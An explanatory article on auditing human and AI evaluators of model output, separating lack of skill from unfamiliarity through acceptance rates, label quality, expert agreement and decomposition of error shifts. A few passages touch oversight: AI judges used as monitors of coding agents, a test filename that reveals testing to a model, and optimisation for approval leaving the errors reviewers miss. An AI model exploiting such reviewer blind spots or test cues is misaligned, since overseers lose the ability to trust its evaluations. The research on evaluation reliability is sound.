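# Telling lack of skill from unfamiliarity in the errors of human and AI evaluators

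## Two reasons an evaluator gets a case wrong

An evaluator is a person or an AI model that judges the output of an AI system. Examples include a software engineer who reads a coding model's patch to decide whether to merge it, a paid rater who compares two chatbot answers, and a language model instructed to mark another model's answers right or wrong. A language model used as an evaluator, whether prompted or specially trained, is called an AI judge. AI judges have become the dominant way to evaluate language models, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026).

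Evaluators often make more mistakes when a new model arrives. They may lack the skill to judge its output at all, or the output may only be unfamiliar, in which case some practice would help. Whoever runs the evaluation has to find out which, because paying for practice wastes money if the evaluator lacks the skill, and so does replacing an evaluator who only needed a few weeks with the new material.

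Evaluators' verdicts matter in training, release decisions and monitoring. In training, developers use human comparisons of outputs to fit a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer, and then train the main model to score well with it. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) recounts how AI feedback has replaced some of the human comparisons. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rates of good and bad behaviour reported by judges directly inform the choice of which model to release. After release, evaluators can serve as monitors. Apollo Research tested this use in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), where 16 language models scored 2,904 records of coding-agent sessions for failures such as exposed credentials and unwanted deletions.

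### Scoring the evaluator

A code reviewer at a software company might spend two years passing or rejecting patches of about a dozen lines from an old coding model. If the company then switches to a new model whose patches run to several hundred lines across many files, is the reviewer still good at the job?

Answering that requires a reference label for each patch, which is the verdict treated as correct when scoring the reviewer's verdict. The label may come from running the project's tests or from a panel of senior engineers, and it can be wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) scores AI judges of code against test results, and treats those results as a reference standard rather than as the truth.

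The validation cases are the labelled cases on which the company tested the reviewer before relying on its verdicts, and the deployment cases are those the reviewer judges in use. The two sets can differ even when no new model has been introduced, because people assemble them for different purposes. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), calibration sets exist to show how a judge errs, while test sets are meant to resemble realistic use.

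On each set, the reviewer's true acceptance rate is the share of good outputs that the reviewer passes, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs passed. The Youden index is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one no better than chance. The counts below are invented.

| | Validation cases (short patches, old model) | Deployment cases (long patches, new model) |
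|---|---|---|
| Good patches passed | 90 of 100 | 135 of 150 |
| Bad patches passed | 20 of 100 | 25 of 50 |
| True acceptance rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Youden index | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Plain accuracy | 85% | 80% |

Plain accuracy hardly changes, even though the reviewer now passes one bad patch in two instead of one in five, because the new model writes more good patches and the reviewer is reliable on those. Collot and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. On 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% broke the rules, one judge caught 76% of the violations and another caught 57%. The second judge had the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless responses, but its Youden index was lower, 0.49 to 0.61.

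The index also has a direct meaning for anyone who compares models. If a share *x* of a model's outputs is good, the evaluator passes a share

*y* = (true acceptance rate) × *x* + (false acceptance rate) × (1 − *x*).

So when two models differ by Δ*x* in true quality, their pass rates differ by the Youden index times Δ*x*. With an index of 0.40, a real improvement of ten points appears as four. This holds only if the evaluator's two rates are the same for both models, but they differ in the table.

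### Capability gap and distribution mismatch

The false acceptance rate may have risen by thirty points because nobody in the reviewer's position could follow several hundred lines across modules they barely know, even after reviewing a thousand more such patches. Or the reviewer may have learned to look for the old model's usual mistakes, missed edge cases and unused variables, and a quick check for those was usually enough to judge a patch. In that case, the new model makes its mistakes elsewhere, and the reviewer has yet to learn where.

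The capability gap is the error that would remain however much the evaluator practiced on the kind of case being judged. Distribution mismatch is the error that practice or training on cases like those met in use would remove. Both definitions depend on the effect of practice that has not happened yet. A bad patch that a reviewer approved looks the same whichever kind of error led to the approval, so reading the reviewer's mistakes one at a time will seldom show which kind they are.

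Suppose the reviewer now practises on 300 long patches, sees the reference label after each, and then passes 15 of 50 new bad ones. The false acceptance rate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30. The 20 points that practice removed were due to distribution mismatch, and the remaining 30 are due to a capability gap, at least for now. Part of that gap already existed, because after two years on short patches the reviewer still passed 20% of the bad ones, and practice had presumably helped as much as it could. So of the 30-point rise in false acceptance from short to long patches, about 20 points came from unfamiliarity and about 10 from long patches being harder to judge. Most real drops in accuracy are probably similar mixtures, and reweighting the validation results to match the deployment mix of cases gives only a rough first estimate of the proportions.

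The capability gap also depends on the evaluator's time and tools: a reviewer with ten minutes per patch has a larger gap than the same reviewer with an hour and a debugger. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those asked to compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before, and 13% felt it less often. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Practice doesn't give a reviewer more time, so errors made in haste count toward the capability gap even though the reviewer may have all the knowledge required. An estimate of the gap is of little use unless it states the time and tools the evaluator had.

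Some errors come from neither cause. For example, a patch may fix a bug by changing behaviour that other teams depend on, and even after an hour's discussion, half the maintainers would merge it and half would not. This is a contested case, one on which qualified experts still disagree after careful review. If the reference label is "bad" and the reviewer says "good", this counts as an error, but neither practice nor greater skill would remove it. Li reports that two experts who each labelled the same 84 records of web agents at work agreed on 89.3% of them. Some of the disagreements must be slips that a second look would settle, so the contested share is probably smaller than the remaining 10.7%. Contested cases still matter because, if they are left in the count, they persist despite practice and so look like a capability gap.

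*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes all three sources of error in people who review research done by AI. Its "alien mistakes" are errors unlike any a human would make, which reviewers may overlook even though they are in principle easy to correct. For example, an AI researcher might name a test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model taking the test that it is being tested. A reviewer who has seen that mistake a few times will look for it. But practice may never help reviewers assess arguments built on concepts that people cannot follow. The paper also describes "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree.

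### Why the two causes arrive together

The two causes are hard to tell apart because new models tend to be both stronger than earlier ones and different in style. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% of the developers who could compare said that they now saw oversized changes more often, and 13% said less often. Subtly incorrect code had become more common for 40% and less common for 26%. Size alone makes code harder to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the size and spread of a change affect both the reviewer's load and the detection of defects.

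But old cues had failed too. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that reviewers used to go easier on someone with a record of working code, but that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. This is almost purely unfamiliarity, because a rule of thumb that worked well on one population of patches is useless on the next. The subtle errors could come from either unfamiliarity or lack of skill. These are also self-reports from people going through both changes at once, who are no better placed than anyone else to say which is causing them more trouble.

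Experiments with AI judges show the same problem under tighter control. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model mark the others' solutions without an answer key. To keep the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the table's terms, its false acceptance rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Acceptance of correct solutions rose only slightly as the solvers improved.

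Zhou and colleagues investigated the reason and found that weak models contradict themselves and make other surface errors, which become rarer as models improve. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to carry the mistake through consistently, so its solution still reads well. This finding fits both unfamiliarity and lack of skill. The judge may have relied on spotting contradictions, and training on strong models' errors might teach it another cue. Or the only way to catch the missed case may be to solve the problem correctly, which the judge may be unable to do.

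Li found the pattern in code, using three fixed AI judges to mark patches from 35 configurations of one coding agent on the same 250 software issues. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from better agents. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its false acceptance rate, compared within the same issue, averaged 0.82, and the Youden index fell as agents improved. With GPT-5 mini as judge, false acceptance ranged from 9.5% for one agent to 90% for another. Comparing within issues rules out the explanation that strong agents fail only on harder issues. Something about the patches themselves misleads the judges, but the correlation, which Li calls an association, does not show whether the patches are more convincing or only different.

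Training on evaluators' verdicts may make lack of skill and unfamiliarity even harder to tell apart. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers optimise a model for approval, the errors that remain are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch. A new model may then differ from the old one precisely where its evaluators are weak.

### How much practice counts

The capability gap is defined as the error that remains however much practice an evaluator gets, but nobody can give an evaluator unlimited practice. If *e*(*n*) is the false acceptance rate on deployment cases after *n* practice cases with feedback, the true gap is the level at which *e*(*n*) settles. Auditors have to stop at some *n*, and they report *e*(*n*) as the capability gap and *e*(0) − *e*(*n*) as distribution mismatch.

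If *n* is too small, the audit overstates the gap because the evaluator is still learning what the new cases look like. If *n* is too large, the evaluator gains skill as well as familiarity. A reviewer who spends an afternoon with 40 long patches gets used to them, but one who spends a year on them also learns how the codebase fits together and how concurrent programs fail, and becomes a better engineer. Suppose the false acceptance rate after that year is 0.24. Under the definition, the distribution mismatch was then 26 points rather than the 20 measured after 300 patches, although the last six points look much more like new skill than familiarity.

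For AI judges too, a few worked examples in the prompt can show what the new cases look like, while training on a hundred thousand labelled patches may teach the judge to find bugs it could not have found before. Tests that retrain the judge are therefore also ambiguous, because there is no natural point at which getting used to a task becomes learning to do it. The practical answer is to fix the amount of practice in advance, at a level the organisation could realistically provide, and to report it with the result so that others can check the claim, as in "a capability gap of thirty points after 300 practice patches".

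### Where the two ideas come from

Both worries appear in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from the AI company DeepMind in which a user gives feedback, a reward model learns from it, and an agent trains against the reward model. Leike and colleagues pointed out that machine-learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data. But the reward model has to be accurate on states the agent has never visited to steer the agent towards the good ones and away from the bad. This problem is known as distributional shift. They knew of no principled solution, but suggested widening the training data, detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a person, or collecting feedback throughout the agent's training.

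Leike and colleagues addressed skill in a different part of the plan. Some outcomes, such as machine code or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem, are too technical or too slow to appear for unaided people to judge. For these, they proposed that agents trained on simpler tasks should help the user evaluate harder ones. They assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) gives this assumption some support, since three models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems more reliably than they had produced them. Even when evaluating is easier than producing, it can still be too hard for the evaluator.

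In the 2018 plan, unfamiliarity was mainly a problem for the learned model, and lack of skill was mainly a problem for the human user. The list of reasons why people cannot evaluate a task ends with domains "otherwise unfamiliar to humans", so human unfamiliarity is counted as a form of difficulty. But a person can also misjudge a patch because its style is new to them, and an AI judge can lack the skill to assess a kind of patch it has seen many times.

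Later research mostly studied the two causes separately. Work on scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, is about how to supervise systems whose abilities may exceed the evaluator's. In a typical experiment, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers better after hearing a debate about them. Research on distribution shift addresses unfamiliarity, and *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) applies it to judges that face a changing population of models. The Youden index comes from a third field, medical testing, and software engineering has a long record of what reviewers miss. Each field covers part of the question, so finding out which cause is at work requires evidence from all of them.

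## Fixing the right answers and setting aside cases on which experts disagree

The code reviewer in the earlier example passed 25 of the 50 long patches labelled bad. Suppose those labels came from automated tests, and the tests were too strict and failed ten patches that work. If the reviewer passed nine of those ten, the audit counts nine correct decisions as false acceptances. With the labels corrected, the reviewer passed 16 of 40 bad patches, a false acceptance rate of 0.40 rather than 0.50.

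Wrong labels also lead to wrong diagnoses, so an auditor has to establish that something is an error before asking what caused it. If the reviewer keeps judging those patches correctly, the "errors" persist however much practice follows, and the auditor attributes them to a capability gap. If the reviewer learns from the feedback to imitate the tests, the "errors" disappear and the auditor reports a distribution mismatch that practice has fixed, even though the reviewer has become worse.

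Reference labels can come from tests, expert panels, or adjudication, in which another expert or a discussion settles the cases on which the panel disagreed.

### Tests that run

Labels from a test suite are consistent but can be wrong, because programmers usually write tests to check one particular change to a program, and such tests can fail other changes that work just as well. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, is widely used to measure coding models. Three expert engineers independently screened every problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4%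 of these problems.

Most often, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In one problem, they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that names the function differently fails. In another, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function while the tests cover three. The engineers chose which problems to review based on o3's failures, so 59.4% probably overstates the fault rate for the whole set, but it still means that at least 16% of the 500 problems are faulty. Reviewing problems that a model keeps failing also reveals tests that are too strict but seldom tests that are too lenient.

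OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks the company had recommended as a replacement. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the whole set. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature. For 9.4% of all tasks, this was the engineers' most common complaint, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

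Lenient tests are also common in programming contests. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) found bugs in 589 human submissions that the contest site AtCoder had accepted, across 74 of 106 problems. An evaluator who notices such a bug and rejects the program appears to have rejected good work, so the evaluator's measured true acceptance rate is too low.

Errors from tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient can cancel out in the overall pass rate. For *CodeAssay* (2026), reviewers repaired the tests and descriptions of 135 coding tasks and then regraded 1,890 programs. The verdict changed for 170 programs (9.0%), of which 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The number of passing programs rose by only four, so nobody could have noticed the wrong verdicts from the overall pass rate.

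Test suites written by AI models need particular care. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), such suites accepted only 4–44% of correct solutions. They also rejected nearly all wrong solutions, as would any suite that rejects almost everything. The paper then ran each suite on solutions known to be correct and discarded those that rejected them. Fewer suites remained, but among them false rejections fell from 58–92% to at most 5%, and they still caught 83–100% of wrong solutions. An auditor can apply the same check to any test suite and add a few known-wrong solutions to detect lenient tests.

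### How often experts agree

Most AI output cannot be tested by running it, so the label has to come from people. The usual way to check a panel is to measure how often its members agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Two experts who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

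Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two experts agree on 88% of answers, kappa can be 0.33 when both give most answers the same label, but it is 0.76 when each passes half the answers. James (2026) therefore cautions in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that raw agreement can overstate reliability when one label dominates.

Several studies have measured expert agreement on a task and then compared an AI judge with the same experts. An early one is *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), in which ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of AI answers to 25 questions from their own field. The AI judge was GPT-4, which newer models have long since superseded. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*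 (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 200 conversations by three communication experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models. In each conversation, one person describes a problem and another offers support.

Physicians have graded AI answers in several studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers correct or incorrect. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians made 1,296 judgments about whether answers met specific criteria, and a fourth settled disagreements.

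| Study and task | Experts with experts | AI judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | 75% | 64% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | 72% | 60% |
| Kumar and colleagues, supportive conversation | median κ 0.58 | median κ 0.60 |
| Philipp and colleagues, one rater against the panel's consensus | κ 0.71 | κ 0.69 (best judge) |
| Buckley and colleagues, five clinical tasks | 67–95% | 68–91% (best judge on each task) |
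| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | κ 0.81 | κ 0.86 |

Each row uses a different measure, so figures can be compared only within a row. An audit that took the dietitians' choices as the truth would give GPT-4 a 36% error rate, but by the same standard the dietitians would be wrong about each other's cases 25% of the time. On most tasks in the newer studies, the best AI judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, so the judges' remaining disagreements with the panel cannot simply be counted as errors.

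However, an AI judge could agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still disagree about different cases, siding with the majority on difficult answers and failing on easy ones. The explanations that Szymanski and colleagues collected point to real errors of this kind. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked such dangers and favoured the more detailed answer. Low agreement among experts also doesn't explain every judge's disagreement with them. On the hardest task that Buckley and colleagues studied, scored on a 19-point scale, physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 68% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 28%.

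Agreement also depends heavily on what the experts are judging. Kumar and colleagues used 21 questions from four rating schemes. Median agreement was 0.76 on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. The wording of the second question leaves more to interpretation. The experts had little or no joint training, and more of it would probably have removed some of their disagreements.

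The choice of experts can also determine which answer counts as right. Crowd workers agreed poorly with the communication experts, with a median kappa of 0.33 in the paper's detailed results, although its discussion gives 0.20. But on six of nine questions about how a reply made people feel, the crowd came closer than the experts to the ratings of the people who had sought support. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers and support seekers both rated generously. Even so, an auditor has to choose whether to judge a reply by professional standards or by whether it comforted the person who received it, before deciding who is qualified to judge.

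### Why experts split, and what adjudication hides

Experts can disagree even when a question has a settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI replies in health conversations met given criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained little of this disagreement, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

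A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians agree that a good reply should admit what medicine does not know, but fill in missing facts about a patient in different ways. It therefore makes sense to check for missing information before calling a case contested. This will not settle every case, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

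Experts sometimes disagree because one of them made a slip. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure how often this happened. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-read a slide showing atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Other disagreements arise because a grader lacks the relevant expertise. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain for that reason, and the median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. If the physicians had been forced to choose, some who abstained would have guessed, and their guesses would have looked like professional disagreement.

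Adjudication then hides most disagreements. In the larger part of the German study, two physicians rated each of 18,000 answers, and 2,770 answers had no majority. A further physician's vote settled 2,537 of these, and in the whole study only 2.0% of answers ended without a consensus. More answers were contested than that figure suggests, because a third vote can produce a majority however divided the profession is, and these physicians never discussed their reasons. The adjudicator's vote gives a usable label but is little evidence of whether a fourth physician would accept it.

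Adjudicators also see only the cases on which the panel split, so they miss errors that the whole panel shares. The faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified had all passed a review by three engineers. Sending a random sample of unanimous cases to new experts is the only direct way to estimate how often a whole panel shares an error.

### Estimating how much error comes from the task

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a low-effort way to separate a model's own mistakes from those that the task itself makes likely. They tested it on four education tasks in which every item receives a level on an ordered scale. The tasks were to classify learning objectives (six levels), classify a tutor's moves in a dialogue (four), rate how far a teacher builds on a student's remark (three), and rate the grammar of sentences by second-language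 writers (four). They used existing human labels for 150 items per task as the reference.

Two education graduate students who had not helped make those labels then labelled 40 items per task, using the same instructions as the models. They worked independently, with no time limit and in batches of 20 to avoid errors from haste and fatigue. If careful newcomers also disagreed with the reference label, the instructions or the concept might be ambiguous.

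The method first sorts errors by size. An answer one level away from the reference label is a boundary error, and an answer two or more levels away is a conceptual error. It then divides each size of error by source. If *h* is the human error rate and *m* the model's,

task-driven error = *m* × *h* / (*h* + *m*) = *hm* / (*h* + *m*).

The remainder, *m*² / (*h* + *m*), counts as the model's own error.

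Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, giving both only the instructions. GPT-5 was more accurate on all four tasks, but task-driven error differed by less than 1% on each. Task-driven error also stayed nearly constant when they changed the prompts. They concluded that better models and prompts reduce the model's own errors but not the errors that come from ambiguity.

Much of this stability follows from the formula, however. The table holds the human error rate at 0.20 and varies the model's.

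| Model error rate | Task-driven part | Model's own part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 14.3 points | 35.7 points |
| 0.40 | 13.3 points | 26.7 points |
| 0.30 | 12.0 points | 18.0 points |
| 0.20 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |

When the model's error rate falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the task-driven part falls by one percentage point and the model's own part by nine. The split would be the same even if the newer model had improved only on ambiguous items, for instance by learning the habits of the people who made the reference labels. In general, a small change in *m* changes the task-driven part by only (*h* / (*h* + *m*))² times as much, which is about 8% when *h* is 0.20 and *m* is 0.50. The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that the method has separated two real sources of error.

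The last row shows another problem, which is that the formula uses only the two error rates and not which items were wrong. Suppose the people and the model depart from the reference label on the same 20% of items, all of them ambiguous. The task then explains all of the model's error, but the formula attributes only half of that error to the task. It would give the same result if the people and the model had erred on entirely different items.

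Counting joint errors would use more of the data. If an annotator gets 8 of 40 items wrong and a model gets 16 wrong, they should both be wrong on about three items by chance. Eight joint errors would mean the model missed every item the annotator missed, a good reason to examine those items. Even then, the annotator and the model might share a misunderstanding that an expert would not have.

The human error rate also has weaknesses as a measure of ambiguity. It includes mistakes that the two students made from inexperience, even though they had a background in education and were given a tutorial. It is also imprecise, because the main results use 20 items per task. If an annotator errs on 4 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate is about 8% to 42%. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with 30 and 40 items, which is somewhat reassuring, but those samples are still small.

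Some of what the formula classifies as task-driven may also be distribution mismatch. On the task about teachers' replies, the students made mostly boundary errors, and a prompt optimised with 200 labelled examples improved the model's accuracy substantially. An evaluator can learn from examples where a particular project draws the line between two levels. If an error disappears once the evaluator has seen where the line is, it did not come from a contested case. Accuracy improved very little on the tutoring task, where the students' errors were mostly conceptual.

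The newcomers are the most useful part of the method, and the formula adds little to what they reveal. With a few hours of work, they show whether a competent person can reach the reference label from the written instructions alone, and their errors identify particular cases to review.

### Why agreement among judges is not enough

If unclear instructions cause evaluators to disagree, clearer instructions should make them agree more and might also make them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five AI judges from three companies. They split each scoring rubric into clauses and identified the ones the judges disagreed on most. Another model then rewrote only those clauses, without seeing any human ratings. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses chosen at random.

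The result was clearest on news summaries that human experts had rated. Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for larger panels. The rewriting raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the control clauses had almost no effect. Agreement with the experts, measured as a rank correlation, changed from 0.501 to 0.494, which is well within statistical uncertainty. On health conversations and chat dialogues, the rewriting had no reliable effect on either kind of agreement.

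An editor can clarify a clause with two possible readings by choosing one, but the editor had no way of knowing which reading the experts had used, so the judges could converge on the wrong one. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find ambiguous clauses, and then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses mean.

In their preliminary checks, one criterion was meant to pass only replies that ask the user no follow-up questions. Two judges passed a reply that consisted entirely of such questions, though one of the judges had first correctly explained that the reply failed. AI judges can share errors, so their unanimous agreement cannot establish a reference label or show that a case is uncontested.

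### A rule for marking a case as contested

Two experts are too few to identify contested cases. If the profession divides evenly on a case, two experts will still agree half the time, and the case will look settled. With five experts, at least two will take each side in 62.5% of such cases. A clear case is less likely to look contested. If each of the five experts independently gets it wrong 10% of the time, two or more will be wrong about 8% of the time. If careful review halves the individual error rate, this falls to about 2%.

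These figures suggest the following rule for cases that need expert labels:

1. Five qualified experts judge the case separately, without seeing the evaluator's verdict. Anyone who lacks the expertise abstains, and another expert takes that place.
2. If they are not unanimous, the auditor looks for missing context or ambiguous instructions and corrects whatever can be corrected.
3. The experts read one another's reasons and judge again, separately.
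4. If at least two experts still support each verdict, the case is contested. Otherwise the majority verdict becomes the reference label.

The threshold of two is a convention, and an auditor should set it before seeing any results. If the labels come from tests, the experts can review the tests along with the output, since the output may have failed a test because of a requirement that nobody stated. If the second step adds context or changes the instructions, the evaluator needs the same information before the auditor scores it, because its errors may otherwise reflect only a lack of information.

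Convening five experts only for cases where the evaluator and the reference label disagree saves money, but it makes the evaluator look better than it is, because reviewing only apparent errors can only remove errors from the count. A random sample that includes apparent successes avoids this bias, and the auditor can use it to estimate the shares of wrong labels and contested cases in the full set.

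The auditor should exclude contested cases from the main false acceptance and true acceptance rates, since neither verdict on them is an error, but should still report how many there were, separately for validation and deployment. If 3% of the old model's outputs were contested and 10% of the new model's are, the organisation will more often have to decide for itself what it wants to accept.

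## Splitting a fall in accuracy by type of case

Once the labels are settled and the contested cases set aside, an auditor can compare the error rate on the validation cases with the higher rate on the deployment cases and look for the cases that account for the difference. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for doing this with prediction models, such as one that uses census data to predict whether a person has a job. The method also works for evaluators, since it requires only a description of each case and a record of whether the verdict was wrong.

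The method divides the rise in error into three terms. The mix term is the error added because hard cases of kinds the evaluator already knew have become more common. The changed-relation term is the error added because the relation between a case's appearance and the right verdict has changed, so cases that look the same as before now get the wrong verdict more often. The new-case term is the error added by poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in validation.

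### Four averages and a telescoping sum

An auditor can compare error before and after only on types of case that occur in both sets. Cai and colleagues therefore introduce a shared distribution, an imaginary mix that contains only such types. If *p*(*x*) is the share of validation cases of type *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the share of deployment cases of that type, the shared distribution is

*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)),

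where ∝ means that the shares are scaled to add up to 1. A type gets a large share if it is common in both sets, and none if it is missing from either.

Let *v*(*x*) be the evaluator's error rate on type *x* in validation and *d*(*x*) the error rate on that type in deployment. The method uses four averages:

- *E*₁ = Σ *p*(*x*)*v*(*x*), the error measured in validation
- *E*₂ = Σ *s*(*x*)*v*(*x*), validation error rates applied to the shared mix
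- *E*₃ = Σ *s*(*x*)*d*(*x*), deployment error rates applied to the shared mix
- *E*₄ = Σ *q*(*x*)*d*(*x*), the error measured in deployment

The total rise is then a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate values cancel:

*E*₄ − *E*₁ = (*E*₂ − *E*₁) + (*E*₃ − *E*₂) + (*E*₄ − *E*₃).

The brackets are, in order, the mix term, the changed-relation term and the new-case term. Each step changes only the mix of cases or only the error rates.

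Suppose a reviewer was validated mostly on routine patches, with some difficult ones that changed concurrent code. A new model then writes more of the difficult patches, and also writes patches that restructure several modules at once, which the reviewer has never seen. The figures are invented.

| | Routine | Difficult | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of validation cases, *p* | 80% | 20% | 0% |
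| Share of deployment cases, *q* | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Error in validation, *v* | 5% | 30% | none measured |
| Error in deployment, *d* | 5% | 35% | 40% |
| Shared distribution, *s* | 64.5% | 35.5% | 0% |

The last row is based on *pq*/(*p* + *q*) for each type, which is 0.8 × 0.3 / 1.1 = 0.218 for routine cases and 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.120 for difficult ones. Dividing each value by their sum gives 64.5% and 35.5%. The four averages follow.

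| Average | Value | Step from the previous average |
|---|---|---|
| *E*₁ | 10.00% | |
| *E*₂ | 13.87% | mix term, 3.9 points |
| *E*₃ | 15.65% | changed-relation term, 1.8 points |
| *E*₄ | 28.00% | new-case term, 12.4 points |

The terms add up to 18 points before rounding.

### Estimating the terms with a classifier

Real cases seldom come sorted into three types. An auditor is more likely to have a list of features for each patch, such as its length, the number of files it touches and its programming language, and few patches will share exactly the same values. This makes it impossible to count *p* and *q*, so Cai and colleagues reweight the cases instead.

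To make the validation cases resemble the shared mix, each must count in proportion to *s*/*p*, which is proportional to *q*/(*p* + *q*). If the two sets are the same size, this is the probability that a case with those features came from deployment. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can estimate it:

1. Pool the two sets and train a classifier to predict, from the features alone, which set each case came from. This step uses no reference labels.
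2. For each case, record the predicted probability π that it came from deployment, using a classifier trained on other cases.
3. If α is the share of the pool that came from deployment, give each validation case the weight π / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)), and each deployment case the weight (1 − π) / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)).
4. The weighted average error on the validation cases is *E*₂ and the weighted average error on the deployment cases is *E*₃.

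In the worked example, with 1,000 cases in each set, an ideal classifier would give a probability of 0.27 for routine cases, 0.60 for difficult ones and 1 for new ones. A difficult validation case therefore counts 2.2 times as much as a routine one, and the new cases do not count towards *E*₃.

Cai and colleagues recommend checking that the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated and that their average matches the true share of deployment cases. They used random forests for census data, and their code is public. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applied the same method through WhyShift, an open-source package.

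The method applies only to measures that are averages over cases. The Youden index is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, and each rate is such an average. An auditor can therefore run the decomposition on the bad outputs alone to explain a rise in the false acceptance rate, and on the good outputs alone to explain a change in the true acceptance rate. This is usually more informative than decomposing the overall error rate.

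### What the terms suggest about the cause

The mix term of 3.9 points comes from cases that already gave the reviewer trouble. If the reviewer had plenty of practice on concurrent code and still got 30% of those patches wrong, most of this term reflects a capability gap. But difficult patches were only a fifth of the validation cases, and the reviewer may have seen few of them before. An AI judge working from a prompt may have had no practice on them.

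A changed-relation term suggests that old cues have stopped working, which would be distribution mismatch. It can also arise if a stricter panel labelled the deployment cases, the reviewer had less time, or an AI judge's provider updated the model. The evaluator may also lack information that did not matter before.
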